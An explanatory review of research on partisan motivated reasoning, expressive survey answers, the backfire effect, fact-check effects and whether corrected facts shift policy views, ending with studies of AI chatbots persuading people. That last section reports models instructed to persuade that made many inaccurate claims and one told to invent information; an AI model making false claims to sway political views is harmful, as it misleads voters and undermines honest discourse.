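Another objection is that people don't encounter political news in this form. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with realistic information, where researchers can't calculate the correct response. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same beliefs whatever order they receive information in. Motivated reasoning should make the order matter. Someone who already knows that their party supports a proposal can dismiss arguments against it as they read them, while someone who finds out afterwards has already let those arguments influence their view.

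In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present either party's politicians as the supporters. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the endorsements.

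People were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians supported it than when the other party's did. Seeing an argument in favour rather than one against raised support by only 5.5 points. Participants also found arguments more persuasive when they already agreed with them. Although many researchers would have taken these results as signs of motivated reasoning, seeing the endorsements first did not make them more influential. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data rule out an increase of even one point.

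In the second study, which left the parties out, researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each proposal. People who learned their side only after reading the information ended up about 7 points more favourable to a proposal if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. For people who knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 points. The opinions they reported along the way suggest that they were already leaning towards their assigned side as they read. Having to defend a position seems to bias how people take in information, even when they did not choose the position.

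The first study does not rule out motivated reasoning on other issues. Few voters have strong feelings about ranked-choice voting, and Little and Nunnari chose such proposals because nobody would believe a random endorsement on abortion. Thaler's topics were much more divisive, which may be why he found a bias and they did not. Little and Nunnari also measured how people would vote rather than what they believed about the facts. Because everyone in their study received the same information, they could not detect bias in what people choose to read.

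Their test also cannot detect a motive that shaped someone's prior beliefs but has no further influence. Little and Nunnari say that no experiment is likely to detect this, because such a person responds to new evidence exactly like someone who formed the same beliefs without that motive. They consider this less worrying than bias in handling new evidence, since people who differ only in their prior beliefs will eventually agree if they see enough of the same information.

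*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also concludes that earlier research does not justify the claim that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. If Little and Nunnari are right that arguing encourages such reasoning, politicians and activists may be more prone to it than the voters psychologists usually study.

### Answers that people don't believe

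All of these experiments rely on participants saying what they think. Two studies published in 2015 gave reasons to doubt that they do. John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions where one answer flattered a party, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Paying some participants small amounts for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

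If people are paid only for correct answers, those who have no idea lose nothing by picking the answer that favours their party. Paying them for "don't know" as well gives them a reason to stop guessing. Bullock and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent disagreement about facts might be an illusion.

In the other study, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked people about the state of the economy, which voters tend to describe more favourably when their own party holds the presidency. Paying people for correct answers reduced this partisan difference by roughly half, and so did asking them to answer accurately. Since the request worked without payment, part of the original gap may have come from people using a factual question to give their opinion of the president.

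The clearest case of insincere answers comes from a survey in January 2017, after Donald Trump's press secretary insisted that Trump had drawn the largest inauguration crowd ever. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly much larger, yet 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters.

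Anyone can see the answer, so the extra wrong answers are hard to explain except as displays of support. But 85% of Trump's voters answered correctly, even though they were asked during a public row about the subject. The experiment shows that expressive responding exists, but not that it is common. It also doesn't measure how often people do it when the truth is less obvious and a partisan answer feels less like a lie.

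The payment studies have a different weakness. Money may encourage people to think harder or remember more carefully, in which case their unpaid answers were careless, not dishonest. Some people may also give the answer they expect the researchers to reward. Someone who thinks the official unemployment figures are fake can still repeat them for a dollar. So although payment reduced the partisan gap by half or more, the insincere share of that gap was probably smaller than the reduction.

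Later researchers have mostly found that people mean what they say, at least about well-known political controversies. In 2018, Adam Berinsky published several experiments on two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that US officials knew about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. Hardly any of the methods he tried for discouraging insincere answers reduced the number of people who endorsed the rumours. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair reached a similar conclusion about Republicans who said that Joe Biden won the 2020 election by fraud. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid people for correct answers on various political topics and found that most of the partisan gap remained. When they let participants look up information before answering, many still preferred sources that favoured their own side.

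These results are easier to reconcile if people are less willing to give up an answer the more firmly they hold it. A small payment can easily lead someone to abandon a vague impression of past unemployment rates, but a person who has spent months hearing that an election was stolen has a definite belief to report.

Many people do not have definite beliefs about political news. In 11 monthly surveys, Angelucci and Prat (2024, *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*) showed 15,000 Americans one true and one fake news story and asked them to pick the true one. Of the participants, 47% confidently chose the true story, only 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the other half were unsure. If a survey doesn't let unsure people say so, it will record their guesses as beliefs, and if they guess in favour of their party, it will record a partisan divide. Such guesses are not really lies, but they also don't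 show that people are convinced of falsehoods.

### Are left and right equally biased?

Some psychologists have long argued that conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning, because on average they have a greater need for certainty and order. Peter Ditto and colleagues tested this in 2019 by combining 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. Each experiment gave liberals and conservatives information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. Both groups judged the information more favourably when it suited them, and to almost the same degree (a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives).

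Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this was a false equivalence. They argued that the experiments could not separate bias from the reasonable influence of prior beliefs. If liberals have better grounds for their beliefs about the climate, for example, they are right to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts them. The same reaction could be sensible in one group and biased in the other, and averaging 51 experiments would not reveal the difference. They also cited research in which liberals scored higher on tests of reflection and open-minded thinking.

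Ditto and colleagues accepted that prior beliefs might explain some of the results but replied that those beliefs could themselves be products of bias. That is possible, but it isn't evidence that the two sides are equally biased. If these experiments can't establish how biased either group is, they can't establish that the amounts are equal. The objection also applies to people who think conservatives are more biased, since they have often relied on similar experiments.

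Later studies have not found much difference in bias between left and right. Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston tested for greater bias among conservatives in a set of large survey experiments and concluded in 2022 that there was little sign of it. Little and Nunnari, whose design deals with the problem of prior beliefs, found much the same pattern among Democrats and Republicans in both of their studies. Neither party showed any effect of order in the first study, and members of both became more biased in the second when they knew which side they would have to argue.

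Partisans can be equally biased and still differ in accuracy. In 2021, Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond reported on a six-month study in which Americans repeatedly judged political claims that had been circulating widely online. Conservatives were worse at telling true claims from false ones, mainly because the most widely shared falsehoods tended to favour the right, while the most widely shared truths tended to favour the left. If two people are equally inclined to believe good news about their own side, the one who hears more false good news will make more mistakes. Levy's account also predicts this, since he locates the problem in people's sources rather than in their reasoning.

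### Why the cause matters

How to reduce disagreement about gun laws depends on what causes it. If people like Bob distrust the researchers, more studies by the same researchers will not change their minds, and may widen the gap by persuading only people like Ann. It would make more sense to have sceptics help design the research, or to publish the methods before anyone knows the results. Bob could then no longer assume that the researchers would have reported the same thing whatever they found.

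If people have a motive to reject a finding, a more trustworthy study may not help, because they will look harder for flaws in it. Kahan proposes changing what accepting the fact implies about a person, though this had only modest success in his geoengineering experiment. Little and Nunnari's results suggest a simpler measure, letting people consider the evidence before they have to take a side. For example, a citizens' panel could read about a proposal before debating it.

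If people give a false answer only to show loyalty to their party, they may already know the fact and need no persuading. A pollster can test for this by asking people to answer accurately, paying for correct answers or making it easy to say "I don't know". But people who don't believe what they tell a pollster may still mislead others by repeating it in public, and politicians who read the poll may act as though voters believed it.

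A remedy can work without showing why people rejected a study. For example, people like Bob might become more willing to accept the study if a Republican hunter presented it. That could mean they had distrusted the original researchers. It could also mean that agreeing with a fellow hunter no longer felt like siding with the enemy, or that they now felt free to admit something they had known all along.

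## When people accept a correction, do their positions change?

Research suggests that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, at least for a while, but often leave their positions unchanged. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty believes that executions deter murder, and then reads that the evidence doesn't support this. The correction will change her position only if she gives up the belief about deterrence and her support for the death penalty depends on that belief. Before this research, in the 2010s, many journalists and academics thought that corrections failed to change false beliefs, or even strengthened them.

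### The backfire effect

Pessimism about corrections comes largely from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news report about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students also read that the Duelfer Report, an official US investigation, had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated how much they agreed with the claim that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them before US forces arrived.

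Among students who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the increase among conservatives a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who argue against an unwelcome correction call to mind reasons for their original belief and end up more convinced of it. If conservatives had merely distrusted the news source, they should have ignored the correction rather than agreed more.

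Only 33 of the students in the original Iraq experiment were conservatives, so the result depends on few people. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They saw a backfire effect in two of their five experiments, the original Iraq one and one on the claim that tax cuts increase government revenue.

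The wording of the 2005 question may also have contributed. The statement that students had to judge included the claim that Saddam had hidden the weapons. A student who was sure the weapons had existed might naturally conclude this after reading that investigators had found none. Nyhan and Reifler used a simpler statement in 2006 and list the new wording among the possible reasons for the different result. Some conservatives in 2005 may therefore have accepted that investigators had found no weapons, but explained it in a way that suited their view of the war.

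Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire effects on 52 political issues, in experiments with more than 10,000 people, and found none. Ideology affected how far people moved on about 80% of the issues, but they still moved towards the facts. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan concludes that such effects are extremely rare. He also complains that journalists and other researchers had exaggerated the original finding, which never supported the claim that all corrections are counterproductive.

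### How far corrections change beliefs

Several researchers have combined the results of many experiments on corrections. They usually measure the effect as *d*, the difference in average scores between people who did and didn't see a correction, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). *Fact-Checking* (2020), by Nathan Walter and colleagues, covers 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants and puts *d* at 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 61% of people who read a fact-check would be more accurate than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect.

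Fact-checks had a smaller effect when they refuted only part of a claim or concerned a statement made during a campaign. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also substantially limited the effect.

Research on scientific misinformation at first seemed much more discouraging. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) analysed 205 results from 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful". Their estimated effect (*d* = 0.19) was not distinguishable from zero, and it fell to 0.11 when they corrected some coding errors.

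The low figure comes from averaging two different measurements. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100 before they read any misinformation, 60 after reading it and 40 after a correction. The correction has lowered their belief by 20 points, but it is still 20 points higher than at the start. Chan and Albarracín counted the drop after a correction as positive and the remaining increase as negative, and averaged them. In this example the average would be zero, although the correction reversed half of the misinformation's effect.

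Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same objection and estimate that about a third of the papers citing the meta-analysis took it to mean that corrections of scientific misinformation do little or nothing.

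In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) dispute that count and defend the pooling. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both outcomes, so pooling let them use all the data. They also wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs rather than just weaken them. That is a reasonable question, but most readers would take "not successful" to mean that people ignored the corrections. When Chan and Albarracín look only at how much the corrections reduced false beliefs, they estimate *d* at 0.39.

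Even that figure may be too high. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers tend not to publish experiments in which a correction failed. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, because they combine experiments that tested very different things. His objection also applies to the 0.29 for political fact-checks. The averages are better evidence that corrections generally work than of how well a particular one will.

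Corrections also wear off. During the 2017 British election campaign, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues tested a fact-check of the claim that migrants from the European Union were putting unprecedented pressure on the National Health Service (*Correcting campaign misinformation*, 2024). The fact-check explained that migration had added to the health service's costs, but much less than new treatments, inflation and rising wages. The 1,841 participants, only some of whom read the fact-check, rated their belief in the claim on a five-point scale. Immediately afterwards, readers were between 0.19 and 0.30 points more accurate than non-readers, depending on which source the researchers named. When the researchers asked again, an average of 16 days later, the difference had disappeared.

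People who had voted to leave the European Union responded to the fact-check when it came from an independent organisation or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*, but mostly resisted the same text when it came from the left-leaning *Guardian*. They may have been protecting their identity, but they may also have trusted *The Guardian* less on this subject, as Levy's account of trust would predict.

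Nyhan thinks false beliefs last mainly because the effects of corrections fade and corrections often don't reach the people who need them, while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the proportion had fallen to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. But Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even Donald Trump's supporters changed their views about fraud in the 2020 election when researchers showed them fact-checks. Most of this research tested short written corrections, not conversations with a chatbot that can answer a person's own objections.

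### From beliefs to positions

The longest series of tests of the second step concerns immigration. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey, the average guess was 28% of the population when the true figure was 12%, according to the political science site Good Authority. People who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect correcting the estimates to reduce the hostility.

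*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments, run over 11 years, on whether telling people the true immigrant share of the population changes their views on immigration. People did learn from the information. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who only read the true figure, and by 11 points among those who had guessed just before reading it. But their views on whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants did not consistently change.

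An earlier version of the paper, by Hopkins and colleagues (2016), gives detailed results for the first few experiments. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted to reduce immigration. Compared with people who had only guessed the number of immigrants, those who learned the true figure scored 0.24 points higher in 2006 and 0.29 points lower in 2008. In two surveys in 2010, they scored 0.23 and 0.04 points higher. The first three results point in different directions, though each might have passed for a real effect on its own. People whose guesses were furthest from the truth responded no more to the correction than anyone else.

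Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the estimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Someone who dislikes immigration may pick a high number because it seems to fit, much as moral coherence would predict. Or the number may not matter much to people. A voter who worries that immigrants lower wages or don't learn English can worry just as much whether immigrants make up 12% or 28% of the population.

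Fact-checks of politicians have shown a similar gap. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report two experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign. In the first, participants read a news article about Trump's speech at the Republican convention, which had suggested that crime was rising sharply. Some versions of the article included official figures showing that violent crime had fallen over the long term. Participants then rated how much they thought crime had risen or fallen on a scale from 1 to 5.

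Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 when the article left out the official statistics and 3.31 when it included them. Among supporters who also read a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics, the average was still only 3.62. Trump's supporters accepted much of the correction even though they considered the article less fair and the statistics less accurate when the article included the fact-check.

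The fact-check hardly changed supporters' opinion of Trump. On a five-point favourability scale, supporters who saw it rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 points lower in another than those who saw only his claim. Either difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, people read a fact-check of Trump's claims about jobs just after a televised debate. This fact-check also made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing their attitude to him.

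This is only a loose test of whether facts change moral or political positions, because opinions of a candidate depend on many things besides one statement. A voter who supports Trump for his views on abortion or judges has little reason to abandon him over a crime statistic. Supporters may also expect all politicians to exaggerate, in which case they learned nothing new about him from the correction.

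Climate change allows a closer look at where the effect gets lost. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers told some of 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Beforehand, participants had underestimated this agreement by an average of 12 percentage points. The effect of the message shrank with each step from what scientists think towards what governments should do:

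| What the researchers measured | Effect of the message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Participants' own beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The first figure partly reflects memory, since people who have just read "97%" can repeat it without much thought. The others show how much a correction's effect may shrink from one belief to the next. The effect on people's own beliefs was about a fifth of the effect on their estimates of scientific agreement (0.10 versus 0.47). If the effect on support for public action were a fifth of that 0.10, *d* would be about 0.02, and researchers would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. The experiment therefore can't rule out a tiny effect on policy views, but such an effect would hardly matter in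 practice.

The message worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus by more, including people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists. If these groups had been protecting an identity, we would expect them to resist the message more than others. However, the volunteers were not representative of their countries, and more than two-thirds had a university degree.

Raising a subject can reduce support for a policy, and correcting people's beliefs about that subject may not restore it. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed about 24,000 non-immigrants in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Respondents overestimated how numerous, poor and reliant on welfare immigrants were. Prompting people to think about immigration reduced their support for redistribution from rich to poor. Telling them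 the true number of immigrants and where they came from did not increase that support. A story about a hard-working immigrant had somewhat more effect, but not enough to offset the drop caused by bringing up immigration.

### Facts that do move policy views

Some facts have changed policy views, including on immigration. Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth told Americans about research finding that immigration had not harmed local workers' wages or jobs. People who read about the research became more supportive of immigration and more willing to sign a petition in favour of it. Unlike the number of immigrants, this finding bears directly on a reason many people give for opposing immigration.

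A broader set of facts can also change attitudes. N-IUSSP's *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants* describes experiments in which Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave Americans several statistics about immigrants, including how many there are, how many have jobs and how many speak English. Attitudes to immigrants improved, and the effects lasted at least a month, according to Dolan (2020), in *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration*. The clearest changes in policy preferences were among Republicans and people who had previously opposed immigration, who might have been expected to resist the information most.

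Older experiments that Nyhan and Reifler review also had mixed results. James Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents a set of facts about welfare, which did not change their opinions. They then asked some students what share of the national budget went to welfare and what share should, and immediately told them the true share, which did change opinions. Martin Gilens changed people's views on crime and foreign aid by giving them relevant facts, and William Howell and Martin West did the same for school spending and teachers' salaries.

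A corrected fact can easily reverse someone's position on spending. Suppose a woman thinks the government should spend 5% of its budget on foreign aid and believes it spends 20%, so she wants a large cut. If she learns that it actually spends 1%, she should want an increase without any change in her values, because her position depended on how much she thought the government spent.

Most people's views have no such connection to the number of immigrants or to the share of scientists who agree about climate change. This could explain much of why some corrections changed people's positions and others didn't, but researchers chose these topics for other reasons and rarely asked people beforehand what their position depended on. A better test would ask participants which facts would change their minds, then correct some participants' beliefs about those facts. Merlin Schaeffer and Stephan Dochow-Sondershaus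 are working on *The Promise of Fact-Checking*, a meta-analysis of whether correcting beliefs reduces political division, but have not yet published the results.

### How a position survives an accepted fact

A person who drops a factual belief may keep her position because she has other reasons for it. But people can also protect a position by changing another belief.

One way people can accept a correction and still keep their position is to reinterpret the fact. In 2007, Brian Gaines and colleagues published a study that tracked a group of students' beliefs about the Iraq war. Democrats and Republicans both updated their factual beliefs fairly accurately as events unfolded, but they interpreted the facts differently. For example, students who knew that US forces had found no weapons of mass destruction could still believe that Iraq had moved or hidden them.

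Gaines and colleagues treat the belief that Iraq hid its weapons as an interpretation of a fact that both sides accepted, while Nyhan and Reifler treat it as a misperception because the best evidence contradicted it. The choice affects what a researcher will conclude, since asking whether anyone found weapons may show that the two parties agree, while asking whether Iraq had them may show that they remain far apart. The belief is factual under either treatment, so reinterpreting the evidence this way moves the disagreement to a question that is harder to check.

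Another way is to shift the blame. Martin Bisgaard studied British voters during the financial crisis that began in 2007, while the Labour Party was in power. As the economy worsened, Labour's supporters came to agree with everyone else that it was doing badly, but became less inclined to hold the government responsible. Bisgaard later ran four experiments giving people new economic figures. Partisans updated their beliefs about the economy to match, but assigned credit and blame in ways that favoured their own party.

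Prior beliefs could also explain this. A voter who has long thought that Labour manages the economy well has some reason to look for another cause when the economy does badly. Blame-shifting looks more suspicious when that voter thinks a government controls the economy in good times but not in bad ones.

A third possibility is that people change the standard by which they judge the fact. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025) asked Americans to estimate what percentage of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, and to say what percentage should be allowed to. They told everyone that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, and told some that the figure for Mexican immigrants was about 15%. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but became no more supportive of immigration.

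Those who had overestimated by the most did lower the percentage they considered acceptable, which averaged about 43% among those who had not seen the true figure and 34% among those who had. Rovelo and colleagues think these people learned that fewer immigrants received food stamps than they had thought, and then decided that even fewer should. But they had not planned to analyse this group separately, and among everyone who had guessed too high the change was only 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

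The change might also have nothing to do with protecting an attitude. Someone who thinks that everyone in need should get food stamps, and that 43% of Mexican immigrants are in need, will say that 43% should be allowed to receive them. If she then reads that only 15% receive them, she may infer that fewer are in need and lower her answer without changing her standard.

People don't always reinterpret unwelcome facts. In the 2016 experiment on Trump's claims about crime, the researchers asked participants why they thought crime had risen or fallen. They found no evidence that participants chose explanations to suit their politics, as Trump's supporters could have done by accepting that crime had fallen and crediting tougher policing and longer sentences. Trump's supporters also did not like him any less, so they apparently kept their opinion of him without needing to explain the fact away.

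### Making unwelcome facts easier to accept

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay argued in 2014 that people often deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, a tendency they call "solution aversion". In one of their experiments, Americans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. Only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. About 68% of Democrats accepted it in either case. Another experiment suggested that liberals react similarly to solutions they dislike. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

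The remedy may also have affected how much people trusted the forecast, since some Republicans may suspect scientists of exaggerating climate change to justify regulation. The large difference among Republicans seems to overstate the effect, because in Kahan's geoengineering experiment a more appealing remedy only slightly changed how people judged one article. Offering an appealing remedy may be worthwhile, but it's unlikely to more than double acceptance of climate science outside the laboratory.

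Self-affirmation has fared worse. The idea is that evidence against a cherished belief threatens people's sense of themselves as good and sensible, so they will be less defensive if they first feel secure about something else. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that people became more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment after writing about an unrelated personal value, such as their relationships with friends.

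In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published a set of studies in which separate research teams tried different forms of self-affirmation in politics. The teams measured policy attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories and hostility towards the other party, and consistently found little effect. Writing about a value may still help in other settings, such as when people read about risks to their own health, but it does not look like a promising way to change political beliefs.

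Michèle Belot and Guglielmo Briscese gave about 2,500 Americans the chance to hear recordings of people who disagreed with them about abortion, guns or immigration. Beforehand, they reminded some participants that both sides agreed on basic human rights, or on simple rules of polite behaviour. These participants moved towards the centre on abortion and immigration, but not on guns, compared with those who received no reminder.

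This method differs from the other two because Belot and Briscese measured policy views, not acceptance of a corrected fact. Participants might have moderated their views because they felt warmer towards the speakers, without changing any belief about what abortion laws or immigration do. If so, correcting people's factual beliefs may not be necessary to change their positions, and it is often not enough.

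## Can AI systems change people's minds about politically contested facts?

Conversations with an AI chatbot can change both factual beliefs and political positions, often by more than the short corrections tested in earlier research. Unlike a fact-checker's article, a chatbot can reply to the particular reasons a person gives. But most of the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to have the conversation, and the effects look much smaller in everyday use.

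### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the common view that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. They asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The 2,190 believers then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes, in which it either argued against their theory or discussed something unrelated.

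In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The reduction in belief had not faded two months later, whereas the British fact-check about migrants and the health service had lost its effect within 16 days.

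The conversations also reduced belief in political conspiracy theories, including a drop of about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a similar experiment in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attack was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Believers who discussed their theory with a model became less convinced than people who read a fact sheet or talked about something else (*d* = 0.38).

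### Why the conversations worked

People might have deferred to the AI because they thought a machine was impartial, or they might have enjoyed a patient, friendly conversation. Or the facts might have persuaded them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
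|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of 11 September. The experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the standard effect or more, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument at once, so we don't know which of these matters most.

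In a second experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. These effects are about as large as those from 2024, so there is no sign that a more capable model is much better at debunking.

The effect also does not depend on people knowing that they are talking to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced belief in conspiracies when participants thought they were talking to a human.

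These findings fit poorly with the idea that people defend beliefs to protect an identity. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their families, religions and political groups, and that we shouldn't expect information alone to shift them much. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still reduced belief by about 7 points.

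However, this is a weak test of Kahan's theory, in which people conform because they would lose friends by dissenting. A participant who lowers a rating on a screen doesn't have to tell anyone. And many conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing, aren't associated with either political party.

### From conspiracy theories to policies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied political positions on a much larger scale. Their participants were 42,357 British adults, who took part 76,977 times in total. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again.

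The researchers also varied how the models were told to argue. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Appealing to people's moral values or drawing out their views before arguing worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

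Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers used a model to extract and check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its work with that of professional fact-checkers. They randomised the instructions given to the persuading models but not the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

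Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive methods would move people by about 16 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

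The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones.

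In a companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. In the US, models arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris won some support from the other candidate's voters. According to Nature Asia (2025), evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, and models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

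### One correction and 25 claims

These results seem to conflict with the finding that a single correction rarely changes someone's position. When Hopkins and colleagues told Americans the true number of immigrants, their views on immigration hardly changed.

Part of the explanation may be the number of claims. If each claim adds 0.3 points, 25 claims add 7.5 points, which researchers can easily detect, while most experiments would miss the effect of a single claim. This calculation is rough because nobody has shown that the first claim in a conversation matters as much as the twenty-fifth.

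Relevance probably matters too, because facts seem to change policy views mainly when they bear directly on a person's reasons for holding them. A chatbot can ask for those reasons and address them.

The chatbots also chose facts that all supported the same side. They had instructions to support that side and could leave out everything else, whereas a neutral correction tells people what is true, whichever side it helps. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side experiment showing that such slanting makes a difference. The researchers paid about 2,900 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable view of it or a balanced account of its pros and cons. Those who heard the favourable view ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who heard the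 balanced account, and more than half of that difference remained three weeks later.

Careful listeners should allow for this kind of selection, much as Bob ignored the gun law study because he thought its result was fixed in advance. If they know that a chatbot could produce 25 facts for either side, the number alone should not impress them. Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, yet their views still shifted. They may have found the individual facts convincing, or they may not have thought about what the chatbot had left out.

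The experiments therefore show that political positions respond to information more than strong theories of motivated reasoning predict. They don't show that accurate information would bring opponents together, since models arguing for opposite sides moved people in opposite directions. It is also unclear how the positions changed, because the researchers compared people's policy views before and after the conversation but did not track which factual beliefs changed. A person who came to support a policy may have revised a belief about its effects, given more weight to a value they already held, or both.

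### Faster than a debater

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people, among them 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more.

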